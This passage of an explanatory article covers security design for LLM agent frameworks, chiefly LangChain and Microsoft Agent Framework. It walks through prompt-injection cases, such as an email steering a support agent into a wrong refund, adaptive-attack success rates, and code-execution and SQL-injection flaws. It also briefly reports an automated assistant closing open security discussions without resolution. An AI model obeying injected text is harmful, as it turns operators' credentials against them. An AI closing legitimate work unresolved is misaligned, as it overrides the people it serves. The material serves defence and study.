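# Security design of LLM application frameworks: isolating model output from the orchestration layer

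## What an LLM framework does and why model output cannot be trusted

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Programmers who use one for tasks such as answering customers or updating a database often build on a framework, a library of code that prepares the model's input, interprets its output and carries out the actions specified in that output. Examples include LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework. The code that does this work is called the orchestration layer. It can open files, connect to other machines and use any passwords and keys its operator has given it, but the text it handles may come from anyone.

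Security design for LLM frameworks aims to let a program use model output without giving the program's powers to an attacker who influenced that output. Methods include sandboxes that confine running code, permissions for individual actions, separate models for separate jobs, limits on the kinds of values that can pass between parts of a program, and labels that record where a value came from.

### One cycle of an agent

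LangChain defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". A tool is a program function that the model may request by name. For example, a customer-support agent for an online shop reads incoming emails, looks up orders, runs small calculations in Python and can issue refunds. Its process on the shop's server holds an API key for the model, a token for the mailbox, logins for the order database and the store of saved conversations, and a key for the payment service.

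The cycle begins with prompt assembly. The orchestration layer uses the mailbox token to fetch a new email, then builds a list of messages: the system prompt, where the developer describes the agent's job, then any earlier conversation, then the email. It also sends the model a description of each tool. LangChain takes this description from the function's documentation comment and turns the declared types of the arguments into a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and types that data must have. All this code runs on the shop's server under the shop's account.

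Next the orchestration layer sends the list to the model, with the shop's API key. The model typically runs on its provider's machines and has none of the shop's other credentials. Some providers also run tools, such as web search, but in this design those tools can't access the order database or the payment service. When the reply comes back, nothing in the shop's systems has changed yet.

The shop's server then parses the reply. In LangChain's *create_agent*, the function that builds a standard agent, the reply becomes a message object, which the framework checks for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model for the framework to run a named function with given arguments, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. Parsing is a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, because it turns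 text generated by the model into values inside a privileged program.

If the reply contains a tool call, the framework runs the function. An ordinary tool executes on the server like any other code there, so the refund function reaches the payment service with the shop's payment key. Developers can pass such keys to tools through a run context, which LangChain explains is hidden from the model. This makes it harder for a key to leak into a reply but does little to prevent its misuse. The model doesn't need to see the key, because the orchestration layer uses it to run the function once the model supplies the function's name and plausible arguments.

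The orchestration layer then adds the function's return value to the message list and sends the list back to the model. An order lookup might add the customer's name, the items and a delivery note to the prompt. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or the run reaches its step limit, which LangChain sets to 9,999 by default.

The framework also saves its state. In LangChain, a component called a "checkpointer" stores a snapshot at each round of execution and files it under its conversation. The shop's checkpointer uses the login for the conversation store to do this. An email that arrived on Monday can therefore be back in the prompt on Thursday, when the customer writes again and the orchestration layer reloads the thread.

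Outsiders can write a good deal of what moves through this loop:

| Data in the support agent | Who writes it | Can an outsider control it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop's developers | No |
| Email subject, body, attachments and sender's display name | Anyone with an email account | Yes |
| Prices, payment status, refund history | The shop's own systems | No |
| Customer name, delivery note, gift message | The customer, at checkout | Yes |
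| Model replies, tool-call arguments and Python code | The model | Indirectly, once the model has read any of the text above that outsiders write |
| Saved conversations | The orchestration layer, copying the rest | In part |

Untrusted content is anything an attacker may have written or influenced. Model output becomes untrusted once the prompt has included such content. The danger is that untrusted content can reach a sink, an operation that turns data into an effect, such as running Python, querying the order database or paying out money.

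### Prompt injection

An email to the shop might complain about a late parcel and then tell the agent to refund a different order. If the model complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from the task it was given. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) expresses this as a formula. The program appends data *d* to the developer's prompt *p*, and the model computes *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Nothing in this operation stops *d* from containing instructions.

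The injection is direct when the attacker types into the agent's own input, as a customer could if the shop offered a chat window. It is indirect when the text arrives inside retrieved or third-party content. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the content that can carry it. An indirect attacker needs no account or contact with the agent, only some influence over a document that it will later process. Both kinds differ from a jailbreak, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected refund request may be politely worded and would be acceptable if it came from a different sender.

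Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it, but the model receives no reliable record of that. It processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the markers separating "system" text from "user" text are also tokens, which an attacker can imitate. The model can learn that text in a certain position or format should usually be obeyed, but this is a statistical cue that anyone who controls part of the input can fake.

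Older systems had the same weakness. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trace it to computers that keep code and data in the same memory, and find it again in web injection attacks. In SQL injection, for instance, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and part of the input runs as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's values separately, so the database treats the values only as data. An LLM prompt has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

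Bhattarai and Vu state the observation as a theorem: if a system decides what counts as a command purely from token content and the model's own computation, then some attacker-written text exists that it will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The proof is only a sketch. The probability could also be too small to matter, and the theorem does not show how hard the text would be to find. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such a system will never trust an attacker's text, but experiments are needed to measure the risk in practice.

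### The case for protection outside the model

The argument for architectural separation is that text a model reads can steer the model's behavior, and training and filters make this rarer but do not rule it out. Code that holds privileges must therefore stay safe even when an attacker has steered the model.

Training and filters do not reliably stop a model from following injected instructions. If a model followed them only once in a billion attempts, isolating its output would matter little in practice to most organisations. Many defences appeared to stop nearly all attacks when their designers tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks, against attackers who could adapt to each defence. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition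 with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attempted attacks achieved their goal.

Attacks succeeded against every type of defence in the study. Some defences reword the prompt to mark off trusted text or to repeat the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks beat two such defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters that classify text as safe or malicious, three failed over 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. A method that runs the model a second time on a disguised task and compares the tool calls failed 76% of the time against attackers who did not know about it and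 95% of the time against those who did.

Nasr and colleagues favoured the attacker by assuming ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, giving the search access to the filter's confidence score, which someone emailing a shop would not normally get. But the human participants, some with little feedback, also broke every defence they faced. The study still found some value in filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

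Models have become harder to attack since then, but recent results do not establish that their output can be trusted. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on agents that operate a web browser, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the models. Re-creations of well-known published attacks also failed in all 40 attempts, and removing the protective wording from the prompt did not change the outcome, so training had made the models more resistant. But 140 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the attacks were hand-crafted or copied from earlier work, so they did not test the models against an attacker who keeps revising.

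*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and breached every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the full conversation, and an attack counted as a success only if it was also hidden from the user. Even the lowest rate matters, because an attacker can send another email with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which exceeds 90% within 500 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the risk.

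*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of persistence by testing seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks, with up to 64 tries per task. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After revision, they worked on 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five. Attacks that change something in an application, as a fraudulent refund would, worked less often, but their success rates of 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5 are still too high for a shop to accept.

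The newest of these experiments also has the strongest automated attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. They chose harmless goals because a model may refuse a harmful instruction just for being harmful, which would hide whether it can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. The attacking system could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attacks in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three Gemini Flash models did so in 1, 6 and 10, and three leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in 1 each.

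The attacker's ability made a large difference. Over the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in only 87 when Argon ran it. A robustness figure therefore goes out of date quickly, because it measures a model against current attackers, and both models and attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the Gemini models' external protections, so the main figures overstate the exposure of a deployed product. A version of their attack still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with those protections on and the attacker limited to 25 attempts. They advise against relying on model hardening alone.

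The claim still holds, in a more exact form than in 2025. Training now defeats most fixed attacks on the best models and slows adaptive ones, by a lot in Argon's case, but an attacker who can retry may still succeed. An operator might reasonably accept that risk where the worst outcome is a strange reply, but an agent that can pay out money needs code that refuses improper payments whatever the model outputs.

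Such code also has limits. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means preventing actions that the rules forbid, from safety in general. Architecture can stop the support agent from refunding an order twice, but it cannot stop a permitted refund to a customer who lied about a broken vase, and a human clerk might have believed the same lie.

### Principles from operating systems

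Operating-system designers faced a similar problem when they had to protect data while running programs that might contain errors or serve hostile users. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, several of which apply to agents almost unchanged.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The support agent described above breaks this rule because one process holds every credential. Its Python tool doesn't need a payment key, and its order lookup needs only read access to a few tables.

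Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to start-up and recovery as well as normal operation, so a refund request in a conversation that the framework reloads from storage needs the same check as a new one. They also require a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. This is difficult with agents because the orchestration layer can identify that a tool call came from the model, but not whether the developer's instructions or a stranger's email prompted it.

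Under fail-safe defaults, a system permits only what someone has explicitly allowed. A malicious-email filter instead permits everything it doesn't exclude. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that a mistake in a mechanism based on exclusion allows improper access and may go unnoticed, whereas a mistake in one based on permission blocks something legitimate, so users soon complain.

Their list also includes "separation of privilege", a rule that important operations should need two keys, as when a large refund requires both the agent's request and a manager's approval. Privilege separation, despite the similar name, means dividing one program into a part with special powers and a part without them. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, did this to OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote machines. Before the change, the process handling each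 connection kept full control of the machine throughout, so an attacker could use a single bug in it to take that control.

In the new design, an unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to a small monitor process, which checks the request, performs the operation if the rules allow it at that stage of the login, and returns the result. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The interface is deliberately narrow. For example, the child can obtain a digital signature but never the private key that makes it. The change modified about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, roughly two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed known flaws that had allowed attackers to take over a machine, including some discovered only after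 they had built the new version, and found that the separation would have contained them.

Their method assumes that an attacker fully controls the child. The equivalent assumption for an agent is that an attacker chooses the model's output. Jacob and colleagues draw this parallel, which underlies designs that use separate models for planning and reading. Zhang and colleagues apply it by creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the personal data the task requires, and discarding it when the task ends, so that an injection cannot persist afterward.

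OpenSSH's monitor could decide requests using its own records, for example by checking whether a password matched. The shop's refund function can do this only in part. It can confirm that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price and that no refund has already been issued, but its only source for whether the vase arrived broken is the email.

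## Where frameworks draw the trust boundary and who answers for it

LangChain writes the support agent's loop, another company trains the model, and the shop writes the refund function, chooses the tools and supplies the keys. If a stranger's email leads to a bad refund, LangChain can say that its code worked as designed, and the shop can blame the model. Framework makers have therefore had to state which failures they are responsible for. LangChain does this in a disclosure policy that explains which flaws outside researchers should report. Its staff have also drafted threat models, documents that divide a program into components, mark the trust boundaries between them and list what could go wrong.

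### What the framework checks

In 2026 John Kennedy, a member of LangChain's organisation on GitHub, proposed two documentation changes, both headed *docs*. In the April proposal, he divides langchain-core, the package with LangChain's basic code for prompts, tools and parsing, into 11 components with six trust boundaries (Kennedy, 2026). In the March proposal, he counts nine components and five boundaries in Deep Agents, a ready-made agent that LangChain built on *create_agent* and that can manage files, run commands and delegate work to other agents (Kennedy, 2026). When colleagues commented, the langchain-core proposal was still open and the Deep Agents one was a draft, so both are evidence of how staff reasoned rather than of settled policy.

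The main boundaries in the two drafts are these:

| Boundary | What the framework checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core: model output to parsers and tools | Whether tool arguments fit the declared schema and whether JSON or XML is well formed | The content of the reply, the model's behavior and the meaning of the arguments |
| langchain-core: framework to the developer's own functions | How it calls the function, the argument schema and the handling of errors | Everything the function does, including network and file access |
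| langchain-core: web address to outgoing request | Whether the address leads to the local machine, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service | Whether the calling code uses this check, and whether the domain name later points somewhere else |
| Deep Agents: command to the host's shell | Human approval, a time limit and, in the command-line program, an allow-list | The text of the command and the environment variables it inherits |
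| Deep Agents: request to an outside website | Human approval for fetching a page, and a time limit | The address, the response and any internal services within reach |
| Deep Agents: command to a cloud sandbox | Creation and removal of the sandbox, and quoting of some file paths | Whether the sandbox isolates anything, and what network access it has |
| Deep Agents: file operation to the local disk | Whether the path tries to climb out of its folder | File permissions, file contents and the targets of symbolic links |

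The boundary between model output and tools matters most for the support agent, but langchain-core checks only the form of a tool call's arguments there. Suppose the refund tool declares an order number as text and an amount as a number. A call with the amount "everything" fails validation, but a call with another customer's order number and the amount 80 passes. LangChain could hardly do better by itself, because only the shop's code can supply information about which orders exist and who may request a refund.

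The web-address check in langchain-core guards against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact internal machines that the attacker can't reach directly. The function refuses the addresses of such machines, but it protects only code that calls it. In the Deep Agents draft, Kennedy lists approval and a time limit as the controls on outgoing requests and leaves the target address unchecked. This falls short of the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, because requests can bypass the check.

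Kennedy prepared both drafts with the help of AI models, and colleagues disputed several entries. One pointed out that the Deep Agents draft omitted the boundary at LangGraph's checkpointers, whose saved state can bring an email from Monday back into a prompt on Thursday. Another said that "virtual mode", which Kennedy had listed as a way to confine file paths, "wasn't really done for security purposes". In the langchain-core discussion, a reviewer objected to calling one template language sandboxed, because the sandbox is weak and it is safer to assume the language is dangerous with untrusted input. A developer who relied on the uncorrected drafts would have overestimated the protection at these points.

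### The argument for excluding prompt injection

In the Deep Agents draft, Kennedy puts prompt injection that leads to "arbitrary tool execution" out of scope. As of December 2026, LangChain takes the same position in the disclosure policy for its open-source projects: "Frameworks are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". A prompt injection report qualifies only when the injection is "the delivery mechanism for exploiting an actual vulnerability in a framework's code".

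The argument has three premises. First, LangChain's customers choose the model and decide what content it reads, and Kennedy adds that prompt construction is also outside the project's control. Second, nobody can promise how an arbitrary model will respond to arbitrary text, which the experiments with adaptive attackers support. Third, a maker is responsible for faults in the things it controls. On these premises, a framework that faithfully carries out a tool call has no fault to repair, even if an attacker induced the call.

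The conclusion changes if the same injection reaches a bug in the framework. Microsoft's *Case study securing AI application supply chains* (2026) describes such a bug in langchain-core, where functions that stored data failed to neutralize a reserved key, so the framework could later rebuild an attacker's data as a program object. LangChain fixed the bug in its own code. An injection that delivered such data would be in scope because a correct framework would have treated the data as inert, whatever the model produced.

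LangChain moved toward this rule over about a year. In October 2025 it excluded the tools in two of its packages from bounties and described developers as "responsible for the security of their tools". Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2026, which also covered the company's websites and commercial services, listed prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability" among the reports LangChain would usually decline. The policy always excluded issues that affect only LangChain's users and involve no vulnerability under LangChain's control, but the prompt injection clause, read alone, might have admitted a convincing demonstration of a fraudulent refund. The December text removes this ambiguity by making the decision depend on where the fault lies instead of how convincing the demonstration is.

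This is a sensible rule for sorting bug reports. When a model obeys a malicious email, LangChain's programmers have nothing to patch, and accepting the report as a framework bug might lead developers to expect the next update to fix it.

The premise about control is weaker than the others, at least for Deep Agents. LangChain describes the product as an "opinionated" agent that works out of the box, with file tools, delegation and context management included. Some of its components load instructions and remembered facts from files into the system prompt. The developer chooses the files, but LangChain's code puts their contents in the position that models are trained to treat as most authoritative. So LangChain controls part of how the prompt is built, and the way it builds the rest can make an injection more or less damaging.

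### The objection from a reviewer

A reviewer of the Deep Agents draft proposed listing "context injection" as a threat, and later asked why prompt injection was outside the threat model, since "depending on the environment it interplays with a lot of other components". Kennedy replied that LangChain doesn't restrict which models developers use and so "can't provide any guarantees around model accuracy or safety". Kennedy added that the purpose was to be clear about what LangChain is responsible for and where it has to accept some level of trust.

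The reply addresses guarantees about the model, but the reviewer had asked about the components around it. LangChain can't control whether a model requests a dangerous command, but it does control whether the command waits for approval, which secrets the new process inherits and whether the default setup includes a shell. A framework's maker can decline responsibility for the model's request and still owe developers a careful explanation of how the framework handles it.

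Kennedy's draft supplies some of that account. One of its six threats begins with a "compromised or misbehaving" model that sends destructive commands to the host's shell, and Kennedy lists the controls that should stop them. A prompt-injected model is clearly compromised, so the shell analysis assumes something very like prompt injection, even though the draft excludes it as a reportable flaw. Much of the disagreement would disappear if the draft separated its disclosure policy from its threat model. A disclosure policy has to specify which failures LangChain will fix, whereas a threat model is more useful if it assumes that an attacker already steers the model, as OpenSSH's designers assumed that an attacker controlled the unprivileged process.

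LangChain says in its documentation that Deep Agents follows a "trust the LLM" model. The phrase could easily be misread as advice to rely on the model's judgment. LangChain explains that the agent can do anything its tools allow, so developers should enforce boundaries in the tools or the sandbox and not expect the model to restrict its own actions.

LangChain's Deep Agents is both a library for developers and a command-line program that people install and run. In the discussion, a reviewer asked to treat the two separately, and Kennedy agreed that the distinction was important. Kennedy explained that under CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of flaws, assessors score a library for its worst-case usage, while the command-line program should be secure in "most cases".

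This makes the argument from control much weaker as a reason for LangChain to disclaim responsibility for what the command-line program does than for what the library does. LangChain can point to a developer who chose the library's tools and approval rules, but it made most of those choices for the command-line program. The program's users may be no more able to judge them than the shop's customers are to judge its support agent, though they still pick the model and the files it works on.

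### Microsoft's comparison with web input

Microsoft divides the work in a similar way for its Agent Framework but gives developers more specific instructions. It calls security a "shared responsibility" in which the framework supplies the building blocks and developers validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. Its central advice is that developers should trust the arguments a model supplies no more than what a user sends to a web API. A web API is an interface through which other programs send requests to a server, and programmers have long known that anyone may send it anything.

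The comparison leads to familiar precautions. A tool should check its arguments against an allow-list, enforce types and ranges, and limit string length. If it accepts a file path, it should resolve it to an absolute path and confirm that the path is inside a permitted folder. If it queries a database, it should use parameterized queries. Microsoft also wants developers to sanitize model output before displaying it in a web page or running it as code.

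Microsoft applies the same distrust to conversation messages. It gives high trust only to the system role, which must never contain untrusted input, and treats user messages, tool results and the model's own replies as untrusted. Add-on components that supply history or context can insert messages under any role, including system, so developers should attach only those they trust. Restoring a saved session from an untrusted source also means accepting untrusted input, because someone who tampered with the storage could change a message's role to give it more authority. Kennedy's reviewer had found that the Deep Agents draft lacked this kind of boundary.

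The web comparison is more useful than a general warning because the shop's programmers can tell from it what to write. But it leaves out the requester's identity, which a web server usually has. When a customer logs in to the shop's website, the server can identify the customer and refuse a refund on someone else's order. When the support agent calls the refund function, the caller is the shop's own process, using the shop's payment key. The order number may pass every check on type, length and range and still belong to someone who never wrote to the shop.

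To make the comparison hold, the shop has to supply the missing identity from a source the model can't alter. For example, it could verify the customer's account before the agent starts and put the account number in LangChain's run context, which the framework hides from the model. The refund function could then reject orders from other accounts. It couldn't rely on an account number that the model copied from an email, since the sender could have written any number.

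Microsoft's defaults also leave many security decisions to the developer. Agent Framework runs every tool without user approval unless the developer requires it, though Microsoft recommends requiring approval for tools that make purchases, send messages or delete data. The framework also sets no limits on input length, output length or request rates because, Microsoft says, reasonable limits depend on the application.

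### Three failures of the support agent

Suppose first that an injected email makes the agent refund another customer's order. Under LangChain's policy this is not a vulnerability, because the framework passed on a valid tool call and ran a function that the shop had written. Microsoft's guidance also makes the shop responsible, because it failed to check the arguments and let a payment tool run without approval. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow, so the shop would have to expect that a model with a payment key able to refund any order will eventually refund the wrong one.

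That allocation seems right, because only the shop has the order records and can tie refunds to the customer who is asking. It would change if the shop had required a manager's approval and the framework had issued the refund without waiting for it. LangChain's *Human in the loop* guide explains that developers switch approval on for each tool by name, and a developer who has done so is entitled to have it work. However, LangChain's Kennedy notes in a companion draft for the main langchain package that a reviewer can edit a tool call's name and arguments without the server checking the result against a schema, so the shop's approval page would have to enforce its own limits on such edits.

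Responsibility is harder to assign when a shell command runs on the shop's server. The shop might have built its agent on Deep Agents and, to run small calculations, chosen the component that passes commands straight to the host. LangChain warns in its *LocalShellBackend* documentation that this component has no sandboxing or process isolation, and lists web servers among its inappropriate uses. One of Kennedy's reviewers noted that it is not on by default. The December policy excludes vulnerabilities that occur only in non-default configurations, so a report would probably be rejected. The shop would also have ignored a plain warning.

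However, the same policy names "the configurations developers commonly use" as a focus, so it could cover a risky option if enough developers chose it. Kennedy's draft also says the shell has several protections, including human approval by default, a filter for dangerous patterns and a configurable allow-list. A reviewer asked whether the protection existed only in the ACP server, which connects the agent to code editors, and not in the library or the command-line program. If LangChain published a description of a protection that its library lacked, a developer who relied on it would have a fair complaint even in a non-default configuration.

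The shop could have avoided the problem with a sandbox, which LangChain's *Sandboxes* guide recommends to keep an agent from reaching credentials, files or the network. If a command then escaped to the host, the shop would not be at fault, because it had followed the advice. Kennedy's draft makes the sandbox provider responsible for guaranteeing isolation, and it names LangSmith, LangChain's commercial platform, as one such provider. If the shop had used LangSmith's sandbox, LangChain would be both the framework maker and the provider, so it could not pass responsibility for the failure to another company.

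Responsibility for a leaked API key depends on how the key got out. If a bug in LangChain's code exposed it, LangChain has accepted that kind of failure as its own. Many operators keep their keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. In a reward scale published in one of its repositories by June 2026, LangChain rated flaws in its open-source software that expose environment secrets as severe or critical, worth $2,000 to $4,000.

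The same key could also leak through a shell command that a prompt-injected model requests, because commands inherit those variables. Kennedy's draft records this as intended behavior for a developer's tool, because the user's own shell has the same access. That reasoning works for a programmer at a laptop but not for a support agent that strangers can email, where the person influencing the command doesn't own the secrets. Under LangChain's policy, the shop would be responsible for this leak because it put a developer's tool on a public-facing server.

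The shop might also lose a key with no model involved, for example if an employee publishes it by accident. OSV's *LangSmith SDK* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, shows the damage this can cause. LangSmith stores prompts that applications download and rebuild as objects, and those prompts can include model settings such as the address where the application sends its requests. After a flaw was reported, LangChain made its software refuse other organisations' public prompts unless the developer explicitly accepts the risk, but it did not restrict prompts from the developer's own organisation. An intruder with the shop's LangSmith key could therefore change a prompt and redirect the agent's model traffic, along with any credentials attached to it. LangChain holds organisations responsible for securing their own keys and team accounts, and it advises reviewing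 prompts as carefully as code.

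## Model output that ends up being run as code

An attacker who steers a model gains most when the framework runs the model's output as code. The attack requires that the output can reach a function that executes it without passing an adequate check. An adequate check limits the effect of the output no matter what text the model produces, so a prompt that asks the model for harmless code does not qualify.

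*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the flaw for remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. Under this definition, a framework function is vulnerable if it accepts user input *I*, involves a model *M* and eventually executes code *C*, where *C* comes from the model's response *M*(*I*) or from *I* itself. The definition does not depend on where the code runs, so a function that runs code only in a closed sandbox, with no access to secrets such as a payment key, can meet it and still be safe to use.

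### Execution by design, by accident and without a model

Some products run model-written code on purpose. The shop's support agent writes Python for small calculations, and the framework has to run it. A filter can't reliably make this safe, because the agent has to be able to write programs and a harmful program can look much like a useful one. The shop can instead run the code in a sandbox that holds no keys.

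In other products, model output reaches an interpreter by accident. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an application that passed the model's reply as a template to Jinja2, a program that fills in templates for web pages. Jinja2 evaluates expressions in templates, so an attacker who steered the model could run commands on the server. The application didn't need the model to write templates; the developer could have inserted the reply into a fixed template as a plain value.

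A server may also run an outsider's code with no model involved. For example, a product for building agents may have an endpoint that accepts Python from its developers but doesn't check who sent it. The damage can be just as great, but the fix is to require a login, because isolating the model from the orchestration layer would not prevent the attack.

### LLMMathChain and PALChain

Early language models often got arithmetic wrong, so LangChain had them write code instead. Its LLMMathChain component asked the model to turn a maths question into Python, then ran the result with *exec*, a function that executes any Python program. A user could phrase a "question" so that the model wrote something other than arithmetic. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists LangChain versions through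 0.0.131 as affected. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability.)

PALChain, named after the technique of program-aided language models, had the model solve word problems by writing short programs. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) lists its flaw, CVE-2023-36258, with the same cause and score.

An early proposal for LLMMathChain replaced *exec* with *eval*, which accepts a single expression instead of a whole program. In Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, the security firm Include Security called the change "almost as bad as the initial problem". It stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but a single expression can still call a function that starts an operating-system command. Other developers noticed this and discussed alternatives, including a restricted form of Python and a small container. According to Include Security, an automated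 assistant then closed three of these discussions without a resolution.

Safety, a vulnerability database, lists LangChain 0.0.142 as the version that fixed the flaw. LLMMathChain could still run arbitrary code in version 0.0.245, although by then it was using numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. This looked like a better design because a calculator needs only arithmetic, not all of Python, but Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's evaluation function called *eval* internally without properly checking its input.

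To fix the vulnerability, numexpr 2.8.5 began rejecting expressions that contain certain characters (Miggo, *CVE-2023-39631*), and LangChain 0.0.308 made numexpr an optional dependency (GitLab, *CVE-2023-39631*, 2023). Applications that still install numexpr rely on the character check, which blocks only specific characters. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a small parser that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators would be preferable.

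PALChain had a similar history. LangChain's first fix checked the generated program before running it, but attackers could bypass the check because it did not forbid one of Python's ways of importing modules (CVE-2023-44467). Such a check is secure only if its developers anticipate every dangerous thing a general-purpose language can do.

LangChain eventually dealt with several of these components by moving them. Include Security assessed an application for Consumer Reports that used LangChain's agent for data tables, which answers questions by writing Python. A public database advised upgrading to version 0.0.325 to fix a flaw in the agent. Include Security found that LangChain had described the code as deprecated but had moved it to a package marked experimental, where the published demonstration of the flaw still worked. A function there with "sanitize" in its name only removed spaces,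 backticks and the word "python" from around the code.

Moving the dangerous agent out of the main package and adding a warning had some value. LangChain could hardly have patched the agent to stop running model-written code, since that was its purpose. But anyone who relied on the database entry would have believed that upgrading had removed the danger. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and started trying other approaches.

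### Database queries written by a model

A support agent that looks up orders can have the model write the SQL query. Parameterized queries don't help in this design, because they only protect a command that a programmer wrote in advance.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, studied this design with a 2023 version of LangChain. They built a job-listing website with a chatbot that answered questions from a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot's database login could access every table and run any statement. Using GPT-3.5, they tested LangChain's SQL chain, which runs one query per question, and its SQL agent, which can run several. They repeated each of seven attacks 30 times.

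Three attacks used LangChain's default prompt, which told the model to answer questions with SQL but set no rules about who could see or change data. When asked, the chatbot deleted a table, changed another user's phone number and listed the users' personal details in every run. Because the prompt prohibited none of this, the results are weak evidence of how well the model resists manipulation, and a newer model might also comply.

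Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt that banned changing data and limited what could be read. One attack got around the ban and another got around the limits, again in all 30 runs. In two indirect attacks, they placed text in a database record that the chatbot later read while serving someone else. One changed the chatbot's answer in every run with the chain and 60% of runs with the agent. The other made the agent run queries that its user had not requested, and worked every time. When they repeated the attacks with other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the attacks worked on every model that could reliably write valid SQL.

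The exact rates come from models that are now old. The database login is a more lasting problem, because it gave the chatbot far more access than it needed to answer any question about job listings.

Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences and found them effective, at an acceptable cost in speed, in preliminary tests on one application:

| Defence | How the shop could use it | Main weakness |
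|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | Give the lookup tool a login that can only read a few tables | Doesn't by itself separate one customer's orders from another's |
| Query rewriting | Restrict each query to the verified customer's rows before running it | The rewriting code must handle every form of query it accepts |
| Checking by another model | Ask a second model whether the text looks malicious | An attacker may steer the second model too |
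| Loading data in advance | Put the customer's own orders in the prompt, so no query is needed | Works only when the relevant data is small |

Permissions and query rewriting suit the support agent best, because code enforces both regardless of what SQL the model writes. They also work well together, because permissions prevent changes and rewriting restricts what each customer can see.

### Old web flaws with a model in the path

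Many components besides databases can misinterpret text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes models as a possible "new source of untrusted inputs for existing software sinks". Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight classes of web vulnerability and similarly concluded that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing weakness.

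One example is cross-site scripting, in which a website causes a visitor's browser to run an attacker's script. In a demonstration against DeepSeek's chat page, the prompt contained an encoded script and an instruction to decode it. The page displayed the model's reply as active web content, so the browser ran the script with access to the user's session. If the page had displayed the reply as plain text, the browser would not have run the script.

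Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found documented cases for five of the eight classes, including SQL injection, command injection and requests for another user's records. They constructed scenarios for the other three by analogy and ran experiments on only one of those, server-side request forgery, using a purpose-built ticketing application, five attack scenarios and seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models, which supports their view that the application's design creates the vulnerability while the choice of model affects how often an attack succeeds. Their experiments don't show how common the other classes are in real products.

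### How many flaws involve the model

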